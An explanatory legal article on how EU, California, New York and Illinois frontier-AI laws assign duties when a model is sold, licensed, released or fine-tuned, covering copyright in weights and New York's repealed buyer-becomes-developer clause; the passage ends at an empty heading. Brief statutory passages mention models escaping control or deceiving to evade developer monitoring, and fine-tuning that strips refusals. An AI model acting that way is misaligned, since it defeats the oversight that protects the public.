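# Who Is Legally Responsible for a Frontier AI Model After It Is Sold, Licensed or Modified

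## The laws, the parties and the ways a model changes hands

Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, adopted laws on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The state laws call these models "frontier models" and place duties on the "developer", the person who trains the model. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider", the party that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The US federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, as Third Way notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

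Both terms identify a company early in a model's life, but the model can later change hands. A developer can sell the model, be acquired, rent out access, or publish the model for anyone to download, and recipients can train it further. The legal duties continue for years. For example, a developer must report serious accidents within days, but after a sale the buyer may be the only one with the logs that would show an accident. New York's original statute treated a buyer of all rights in a model as its developer, but the legislature has since repealed and replaced that statute.

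### Weights, compute and further training

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a small amount of code that runs them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. During training, the computer has the model predict a piece of text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of words. Producing the file is extremely expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

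All three state laws identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and set the threshold at 10^26. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 500 billion weights crosses the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations followed by further training of 2 × 10^25 therefore produces a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage would do so alone.

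Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or abilities. It often takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. A medical software company might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, and someone else might use the same technique to remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. Reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards the model's better answers, is also further training, and at the leading laboratories it can require a lot of compute.

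Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. Someone collects a strong model's answers to many prompts and trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce them. The second model's maker may never have held the first model's weights, so keeping those weights secret does not by itself prevent distillation. Companies that sell access to their models commonly forbid it in their terms.

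### Four ways a model changes hands

In a sale of all rights, the developer assigns to a buyer every right it holds in the model and delivers the weights, code and documentation. An assignment transfers ownership, whereas a licence only gives permission. After the sale, the buyer decides whether to retrain the model, copy it or take it off the market. The seller can still run and alter the model until it deletes its own copies. The sale contract can require that deletion, or it can license the model back to the seller, but the buyer cannot use the contract to recall copies that the seller has already published.

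Someone who wants the model can also buy the company that owns it. The shares change hands, but the company that trained the model still holds the weights, is bound by the same contracts, and can change, copy or withdraw the model. The new owner appoints the people who make those decisions. This case is much easier than a sale of the model alone for a law that places duties on whoever did the training, because the company with those duties still has the model.

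Most customers of a frontier developer pay for access to a model through an interface that sends their requests to the developer's computers and returns the answers. They don't own the model or receive its weights. Only the developer can change, copy or switch off the model, subject to its contracts. Some developers also sell fine-tuning on the same terms, with the training done on the developer's machines and the new weights kept there. A developer can also deliver the weights under a licence, for example to a cloud company that hosts the model or a bank that runs it on its own premises. The licensee can then copy and alter the file even if the licence forbids it. To withdraw the model, the developer has to end the licence and trust the licensee to delete its copies.

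Open-weight release means publishing the weights so that others can download, run and change them. The developer can attach licence terms and later take the files off its own site, but copies already downloaded keep working. This limit became an issue with SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, because it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and SB 53 passed without it.

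The state laws use "deploy" to cover paid access, licences of the weights and open-weight release. A developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a developer that sends its weights to an outside laboratory for testing has not deployed the model. Illinois also exempts access mainly for research.

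### The parties

Suppose company A trains a frontier model and sells all its rights in it to company B. Company C licenses the weights from B and fine-tunes them on medical records, and a hospital uses C's version to draft discharge letters. A is the original developer and B is the transferee. C is a downstream modifier, meaning a party that changes the weights of a model it did not originally develop. The hospital is a deployer, the EU AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

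The noun "deployer" and the verb "deploy" do not match in meaning. In the state laws, the supplier deploys the model, and a hospital that merely uses it does not. Lawyers switch between the two senses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's guide to the New York amendments, advises that companies that only "use, deploy, license, host, or build applications on top of" other people's models are not frontier developers. On that reading, the hospital is plainly outside the law. B and C are harder cases because the list does not mention a buyer of all rights, like B, and C has done some training of its own.

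### The timetable

| Law | Adopted | Start dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission fines possible from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Original signed December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
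| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the California law's starting date. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Those changes were made in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which became chapter 96 of the 2026 laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. S. 8828 replaces the entire original article with a text close to California's and moves the starting date to 2027.

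Some accounts of New York's law still rely on the repealed text. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's briefing on the July 2026 signing, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write that New York's law has a $100 million compute-cost test and a threshold of 100 casualties. The amended statute has no compute-cost test, and its casualty threshold is more than 50, as in California.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the whole Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives that date for the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules and 2028 for the framework and audit, but gives no date for the other duties. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the framework and audit have the later date. The transparency report and incident reporting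 have no separate date, so they appear to begin with the Act in 2027. Part of the transparency report will have little basis in the first year, because large developers must summarise risk assessments that they carry out under a framework Illinois does not yet require. California already requires a framework, and most of the companies concerned will have one.

Federal law could still displace the state rules. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), and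 large developers would instead have federal duties on catastrophic risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026) still treats all three state laws as enacted legislation.

Some states may add further requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A New York bill of May 2026 would introduce third-party verification in that state, and the bill-tracking site Smith Moses (2026) shows it in committee.

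### The duties at stake in the states

The state duties centre on catastrophic risk. All three statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

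A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

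Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must issue a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents. These include:

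- unauthorised access to the weights, or tampering with them or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model's use of deception, outside a test, to get round its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

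Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that no other US jurisdiction does. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor, who may have no financial interest in the developer, checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers the framework and the transparency report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model stays in deployment, plus five years. This period is awkward for a developer that sells its model, because the buyer then decides how long deployment lasts.

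The state attorneys general enforce these duties. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they face no fine under that clause if they don't.

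### Regulatory duty and civil liability

All of these are regulatory duties, which a company owes to the state, and it pays the state penalties if it breaches them. Civil liability is owed to the people a company has harmed, who can sue for damages. A company may bear one without the other. If the hospital's model writes the wrong dose into a discharge letter and one patient dies, the harm is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and probably no frontier developer has anything to report. The patient's family may still have a claim, under ordinary negligence or product liability law, against the hospital or one of the companies behind the model. Conversely, a large developer that files a report late can owe a penalty even if nobody has sued.

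Neither the New York nor the Illinois statute creates a private right to sue over a breach, and both leave rights and remedies under other law unchanged. New York's statute also preserves a large frontier developer's ability to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. That argument is useful once a model has passed through several companies.

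## Which rights in a model can be owned and handed over

A contract that sells "the model" covers the weights, the code that trains and runs them, the training data, the documentation and the name. The law protects each of these differently, and it protects the weights least, though they are what buyers mainly pay for. A buyer may therefore acquire every right the seller had and still be unable to stop a stranger from copying the weights.

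### What protects each part

Copyright protects original expression by a human author against copying. Trade secret law protects valuable information against theft and breach of confidence if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A patent gives its owner control over an invention, usually for 20 years from filing, in return for publishing how the invention works. A trademark protects a name or sign that customers use to identify a product's supplier. The EU's database right protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting a database's contents. A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it.

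| Part of the model | Copyright | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Doubtful | Trade secret until publication; contract; EU database right unlikely |
| Training and inference code | Yes, for the parts people wrote | Trade secret if unpublished; patents on some methods |
| Training data | Others usually own the individual works; the selection may qualify | Trade secret; possibly EU database right |
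| Documentation | Yes, for the parts people wrote | Trade secret for internal records |
| Name | No | Trademark |

Copyright in code covers the program as written but not the underlying algorithm. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) notes that copyright law treats the algorithm as mathematics. A competitor can therefore write its own program for the same training method unless a patent covers it. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material, including code, that a machine produced without creative input from a person, and an applicant must disclaim the AI-generated parts of a larger work, as Henderson and Lemley explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

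The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) raised the possibility of using the EU database right for weights, but the right fits them poorly. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The right also requires investment, and the EU's top court has held that money spent creating data, rather than collecting existing data, does not count. Training creates the weights, so spending on it would not count. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, so most American developers could not claim it.

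### The dispute over copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley, a Princeton computer scientist and a Stanford law professor, think copyright probably does not cover model weights in most cases, mainly because the weights lack a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated and partly random process sets the billions of weights. The Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, because the person describes the result and the machine determines how to produce it. Henderson and Lemley argue that engineers' control over a model's weights is similarly abstract, or perhaps even more so.

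Another argument against copyright in weights is that they are functional. The US Copyright Act does not protect any procedure, process, system or method of operation, however it is written down. Weights exist only to make the model run, so they look more like a working part of a machine than a description of one.

The case for copyright in a model rests on the developer's choices in selecting and filtering the data, designing the network and setting the training schedule. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* leaves open whether these choices are enough for authorship. An 1884 case about photography offers some support. The US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and light, although the camera made the image. But the photographer's choices are visible in the portrait, whereas nobody can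 trace the exact value of a particular weight to an engineer's choice, even though such choices affect how the model behaves.

Because training involves randomness, two runs on the same data can produce models with different weights but very similar behaviour. A supporter of copyright can therefore argue that the model's function did not dictate its exact weights, which weakens the objection that the weights are functional. However, the differences between the two sets of weights come from chance, which does not help to show that they have a human author.

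Supporters of copyright in weights can also point to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Copying it is copyright infringement even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from a program that someone wrote, while weights are not.

Another argument is that the weights are a compilation of the training data. US copyright can protect a creative selection or arrangement, but taking everything available on the internet is hardly a creative selection, and the US has no separate database right. The argument is stronger for fine-tuning, where an expert may have picked a few thousand examples by hand. Even then, the developer would have to show that the weights are substantially similar to the protected selection, which is difficult because training may leave little trace of any one example.

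The courts have done little to settle whether model weights can be copyrighted. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that the applicant said a machine had created alone. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). This leaves the human-author requirement in place, but *Thaler* does not decide a developer's claim to copyright in weights, because the developer would name its engineers as the authors. The case against copyright is still stronger for a large general-purpose model, because anyone claiming it must overcome both the authorship problem and the functional exclusion.

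### Weights as copies of other people's works

A separate line of cases concerns whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. A finding that they do gives the owners of those works a claim against people who hold the weights, who could include a buyer, but it gives the developer no rights in the weights.

In the High Court case *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the photo agency Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Wiggin (2025), Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the weights were an illegal import. British law forbids people to import or distribute an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed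 copyright.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an electronic file can be an article. She also treated downloading weights in the UK as importation, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But Getty had accepted that the weights did not store its pictures, and the judge held on 4 November 2025 that a file that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. The developer's copying of pictures during training made no difference.

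The judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point, as *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the case for November 2026. A win for Getty might affect only some ways of supplying a model. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Stability's web service ran on servers outside the UK, so only the downloadable version brought weights into the country. On that view, a buyer that sold access from abroad would face less legal risk than one that published the weights.

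On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics, in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics without deceptive prompting. The court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models' parameters and that it did not need to know how the memorisation worked, according to translated extracts in Taylor Wessing (2025). German law lets developers copy works for text and data mining, but the court applied that exception only to preparing the training data, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025). The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional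 Court Munich I)*.

The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. Suno had argued that its weights held only learnt patterns, but the court rejected this, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*. Short, open-ended prompts had been enough to reconstruct substantial parts of the songs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six works as parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany. Neither Munich ruling was final in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

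The English and German results differ less than they appear to, because Getty conceded the factual point that GEMA proved. An English court might also find a copy inside a model that can reproduce a whole song. The open legal question is whether the ability to regenerate a work from the weights amounts to storing it. American courts have not necessarily had to answer this. According to Taylor Wessing, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* considered memorisation only as a risk to the market for the original books.

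Under the German approach, storing songs in a model's weights is itself an infringement, as Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains. A buyer that loads those weights onto German servers therefore risks a claim of its own, even if it filters the songs out of the model's answers.

Under this reasoning, a developer could in theory train a model to memorise text that it owns, then sue anyone who copies the weights for copying the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer would try this, because it would mean adopting the argument that copyright owners are using against developers.

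### What publication ends

While the weights are secret, trade secret law gives their holder most of the protection that copyright may not. The holder can sue an employee who takes the file or a licensee who passes it on in breach of confidence. Selling access through an interface preserves the secret, and so does delivering the weights to a licensee under a confidentiality agreement.

Releasing a model's weights openly ends trade secret protection for the published file. Competitors can lawfully download it, so it is no longer secret, and taking down the original page doesn't make it secret again. The developer may still have trade secrets in the training data, unpublished code and later models. It also keeps its patents and trademark, whatever copyright exists, and any contract with people who accepted the licence.

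That contract may be hard to enforce. Someone who gets the weights from an unofficial site may never have agreed to it. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright does not protect, because the term would let the seller create its own version of copyright. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model, but it gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms.

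### Assignment, exclusive licence and open licence

The main forms of transfer differ in how much the original developer keeps. The table applies only if the developer has rights to transfer. Its example of a custom licence with use restrictions is Meta's Llama 3 licence.

| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | What the original developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of all rights | Ownership | No rights, unless the buyer licenses some back |
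| Exclusive licence | Sole use within the agreed field, territory and period | Ownership, any reserved uses, and full control again when the licence ends |
| MIT licence | Permission to use, change, share and sell copies | Ownership and a required copyright notice; no control over uses |
| Apache 2.0 licence | Similar permission, plus an express patent licence | Ownership and trademarks; the patent licence ends for a recipient that brings a patent suit over the work |
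| Llama 3 licence | Permission to use, change and share, within Meta's use policy | Ownership of the original materials, use restrictions, a naming rule and the power to end the licence for breach |

An exclusive licence can be close to a sale. US copyright law classes it as a transfer of ownership of the licensed rights, and the developer cannot use those rights itself unless the contract allows it. "Ownership" is therefore an unreliable test of whether a developer has parted with its model, since a five-year exclusive licence counts as a transfer just as a permanent assignment does, even though the rights return to the developer when the licence ends.

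Developers sometimes release model weights under MIT or Apache, standard software licences that place no limits on what a model is used for. A later sale does not undo either licence. Apache is irrevocable by its terms, so a buyer takes the developer's remaining rights subject to it. The buyer can keep future versions private, but it cannot charge existing users for what they already have.

Under the Llama 3 licence, a company that fine-tunes the model owns its modifications, while Meta keeps ownership of the original. Names of derived models must begin with "Llama", and Meta's policy bars uses such as unlicensed medical practice. OpenRAIL licences, which also restrict use, can prohibit any use of a model to give medical advice.

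These restrictions depend heavily on copyright. If a limit is a condition of a copyright licence, a user who ignores it may infringe the copyright. If it is merely a promise, the developer can sue only for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley point out that without copyright in the weights there may be nothing to license. The agreement might still bind the recipient as a contract, but anyone who never accepted it would be free to use the file.

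### What a sale of "full intellectual property rights" delivers

New York's original RAISE Act made developer status depend on a transfer of "full intellectual property rights". Read literally, the phrase covers only rights that the law recognises. For an unpublished model, these would include the trade secrets, the copyright in code and documentation, any patents and the trademark. For a model whose weights and code are public under an open licence, they might include little more than the name and the right to license the code on other terms. The seller of such a model could assign all these rights and still run the published weights, as any member of the public could.

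Ownership could be read more broadly as control, meaning the ability to run, change, copy and withdraw the model. This is closer to what a buyer wants, but an assignment of rights does not provide it. OpenAI's consumer terms assign uncertain rights cautiously, giving users OpenAI's "right, title, and interest, if any" in the model's outputs. The same wording in a sale of weights would transfer any copyright in them without promising that one exists.

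The buyer therefore needs the contract to provide for:

- delivery of the weights, including earlier and fine-tuned versions, with the code and settings needed to run and retrain them
- the training data where the seller may lawfully pass it on, and otherwise a record of its sources and of any copyright claims
- test results, safety documents and incident logs, which the buyer may need to meet regulatory duties
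- a list of everyone who holds a copy, and the transfer of their licences and confidentiality agreements, with their consent where necessary
- deletion of the seller's copies, proof of that deletion, and a promise not to use or disclose what its staff still know
- the trademark together with the business reputation attached to it, since US law does not allow a valid transfer of the bare name.

The deletion clause is especially important if copyright does not protect the weights. Assigning a copyright that does not exist does not stop the seller from using the file, so the buyer needs the seller's express promise to delete it. An indemnity can cover the cost of claims such as GEMA's, but a court can still order the buyer to stop using the model.

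## New York's original rule that the buyer of all rights becomes the developer

The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 had a rule for the sale of a whole model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the bill that passed, placed its duties on a "large developer", defined as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. A company that had only bought a model did not meet this definition. Under the transfer clause at the end of the definition, however, a person who received all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, became the large developer if the previous holder kept none of those rights.

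That status carried heavier duties than the current law imposes. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, keep detailed test records and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

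### The words of the clause

The clause applied to a transfer by "a person", which the Act defined to include individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. Read literally, this had some odd results. A sale to a government agency probably moved no duties, because an agency was not a person. A buyer could also become a large developer by buying from a seller that had never been one. The original Act counted some distilled models as frontier models, so a company's only frontier model might be a distilled one that took $20 million to make. That company would have no duties, because it is far below the $100 million threshold, but a buyer of all the rights in the model would have them.

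The seller had to transfer "full intellectual property rights". Even an exclusive licence was probably not enough, because the developer recovers its rights when the licence ends. If the phrase covered only legal rights, and not control of the weights, a seller could keep a copy of them and still make a full transfer.

The transfer also had to include the right to resell the model. If the buyer could use and alter the model but not sell it, the seller stayed responsible. The seller had to keep "none of those rights", with no exception for small ones.

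If the transfer met these conditions, the recipient became "the large developer", whatever it had spent on training, and owed the Act's duties "after such transfer". The word "the" suggests that the buyer replaced the seller. But the clause did not expressly remove the seller's status, and a seller that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million still met the main definition. The clause and the definition are consistent if the duties attach to each model separately. The Act placed the pre-deployment duties on the large developer "of such frontier model", which after a sale was the buyer. The seller remained the large developer of any other frontier models it had.

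### The university exemption

The sentence just before the transfer clause exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. This suggests that the clause had a narrower purpose, which was to close a gap left by the exemption. A university could train a frontier model as research, free of the Act's duties, and then sell it to a company. Without the clause, the company would have had no duties either, because it had not trained the model. *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie written before the signing, presents the clause this way. It puts the clause under the heading "Carveout" and connects it to the exemption with "However".

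The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the clause more broadly in *RTFB the RAISE Act*. In his summary, anyone who buys all the rights to the results of $100 million of training is a large developer, just like the company that paid for the training.

The wording supports Mowshowitz's reading. The drafters had just written "colleges and universities" in the exemption and could have repeated those words if they had meant only sales by universities. The gap was also the same whoever sold the model, because a company that bought from a commercial laboratory had done no more training than one that bought from a university.

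The Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, explained the exemption in Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview about an earlier version of the bill. He worried that pressure over quarterly profits would tempt companies to skip parts of their safety plans, and he saw no similar incentive in academic research. A commercial buyer of a university's model would face that pressure, which is a good reason to end the exemption when the university sells. But Bores also thought the bill would cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more, nearly all of them public. If he was right, a clause that dealt only with universities would almost never have applied.

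The rule was therefore most likely meant to cover every sale of all rights, with a university's sale as one example. This is an inference from the wording and from Bores's remarks about the exemption. A court would also consult the sponsors' memorandum and the floor debates, including the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the stenographic record for 12 June 2025, the day the bill passed.

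### Reasons for the rule and objections to it

Most of the duties made sense only for whoever held the model. The protocol had to describe security for models "within the large developer's control", and a seller that has handed over the weights and deleted its copies no longer controls the model. Only the buyer can check the logs for incidents or withdraw the model. The ban on unreasonably risky deployment could only work if it applied to the company deciding whether to deploy.

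The rule also prevented a developer from escaping the Act by selling its model. Without the rule, a company that had not trained any models could buy a frontier model and release it without a protocol. The seller might still count as a large developer, but it could not stop the release or see what happened afterwards.

However, the buyer might not be able to perform its new duties. A large developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. But the seller had run the tests, and the clause did not require it to hand over the results. The Act's definition of "deploy" included making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Selling a model therefore probably counted as deploying it, so the seller should at least have had a protocol and test records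 before the sale.

Expertise is harder to hand over than records. The protocol had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, and the developer had to review it every year against the model's capabilities and industry best practices. An investment firm that bought a model would have had to hire people who could do this work, and hire them early. Under the original Act, using a model counted as deploying it, so a buyer that kept the model running the day after the sale needed its own protocol by then.

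The clause also had no rule about violations before the sale. The natural reading is that the seller stayed liable for them, since the buyer's duties began only after the transfer and nothing in the clause released the seller. A court would probably resist a seller's argument that it was no longer the large developer of that model, because accepting it would let companies erase penalties by selling.

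The case is harder when a duty to report is still running on the day of the sale. A developer that learns on Monday morning of a reportable theft of its model's weights has until Thursday morning to tell the state. If it completes the sale on Wednesday, the buyer is the large developer on Thursday, and the buyer's own 72 hours do not begin until it learns of the theft. If the seller says nothing, each company can argue that it missed no deadline.

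### Lab, Buyer and Reseller

Suppose a company called Lab trains one frontier model, using more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $150 million. It sells all its rights in the model to Buyer and keeps none. Buyer later sells all those rights to Reseller. Neither Buyer nor Reseller has ever trained a model.

Lab starts as the large developer because it has spent more than $100 million. Buyer becomes the large developer at the first sale, and Reseller does at the second, because Buyer is also "a person" transferring full rights. The Act then no longer covers Buyer, because only the clause made it a large developer. Lab still meets the main definition because it trained a frontier model, but it no longer has a model to which the duties could apply. If Reseller releases the model without a protocol, the attorney general can seek up to $10 million from Reseller.

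A reseller might argue that the clause covered only the first sale, by the company that trained the model, but then any buyer could free the model from regulation by reselling it. The clause also expressly mentions a right to resell, which suggests that the drafters expected later sales.

If Lab keeps a single licence to go on using the model to answer its own customers' questions, the clause, read literally, no longer applies. Lab has retained one of the rights, even if that licence is worth almost nothing. Lab therefore remains the large developer, although Buyer holds the weights and decides on every release. Buyer can deploy the model without a protocol, because the Act's duties fall only on large developers. The definition of critical harm also covered only harm that a large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model had caused or materially enabled, so the state would have to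 trace the harm back to something Lab did, perhaps to the sale itself.

The attorney general might have an answer if Lab instead assigned every right to Buyer and Buyer then granted Lab a new licence. Lab would arguably have retained nothing, because its permission to use the model would come from Buyer. Both contracts let Lab and Buyer do exactly the same things with the model, but Buyer might be the large developer only under the second.

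A resale could also trigger the rule. If Buyer owns the model subject to Lab's licence and sells everything it has to Reseller, Buyer keeps nothing for itself, as the clause requires. Reseller then becomes the large developer, although Buyer never was, unless Lab's licence means the rights were less than "full". There is good reason to think it does not, because frontier developers often license their models to many customers, and the clause would almost never have applied if every outstanding licence prevented a full transfer.

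| Stage | Large developer if Lab keeps nothing | Large developer if Lab retains a licence, on the literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | Lab | Lab |
| After the sale to Buyer | Buyer | Lab |
| After the resale to Reseller | Reseller | Reseller if the rights still count as "full"; otherwise Lab |

### The rules against shifting liability

When sponsors amend a New York bill, the legislature issues a new "print" with a letter added to the bill number. The A print of the RAISE Act, from June 2025, contained two rules that limited how developers could arrange their liability. Both were already in the Assembly bill as introduced.

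In the New York State Senate's copy of the A print, a contract term was void if it waived liability for a violation or made that liability harder to enforce. It was also void if it shifted the liability to someone else in exchange for using or accessing the developer's products or services. A developer could not, for example, have required customers to pay its fines as a condition of access. The wording of the ban on shifting liability fits such customers better than it fits the buyer of a whole model, who pays for ownership rather than access. A promise by Buyer to cover Lab's penalties might therefore have been valid even under the A print.

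The other rule required courts to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The companies would then be jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the full amount from any of them. The transfer clause made this protection more important because a subsidiary is "another person". Lab could transfer its $150 million model to a subsidiary with no other assets, and the subsidiary would become the large developer. Under the A print, Lab might still have had to pay.

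The B print, which passed, kept neither rule. Like the current law, it barred private lawsuits and let a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Lab and Buyer could agree, within general contract law, on who would bear the cost of a penalty, but they could not change who owed the duty to the state. To hold Lab liable for an empty subsidiary, the attorney general would have had to rely on ordinary company law, under which courts rarely hold a parent liable for its subsidiary. The state might also have argued that the two companies were one "person", which was defined to include a group acting in concert.

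Other changes between the versions affected sellers and buyers. In the A print, critical harm included harm caused by a large developer's "creation" of a model. The B print removed that word, which weakened the link between the company that trained a model and any harm after a sale. The A print also required an annual independent audit, and this requirement began 90 days after a company became a large developer, including by purchase. The B print dropped it.

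The Assembly bill as introduced capped the fine for a first violation at 5% of the compute cost of training the developer's frontier models, and the fine for later violations at 15%. For Lab's model, the maximums would have been $7.5 million and $22.5 million. The formula would have been awkward to apply to Buyer, which had no training costs of its own and would have needed Lab's figures. The A print replaced the percentages with the fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million.

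A commenter on Mowshowitz's post noticed that the download link on the Senate's website led to an earlier version of the bill. Someone who followed it could easily and mistakenly conclude that the rules on contracts and corporate structures had become law.

### From introduction to repeal

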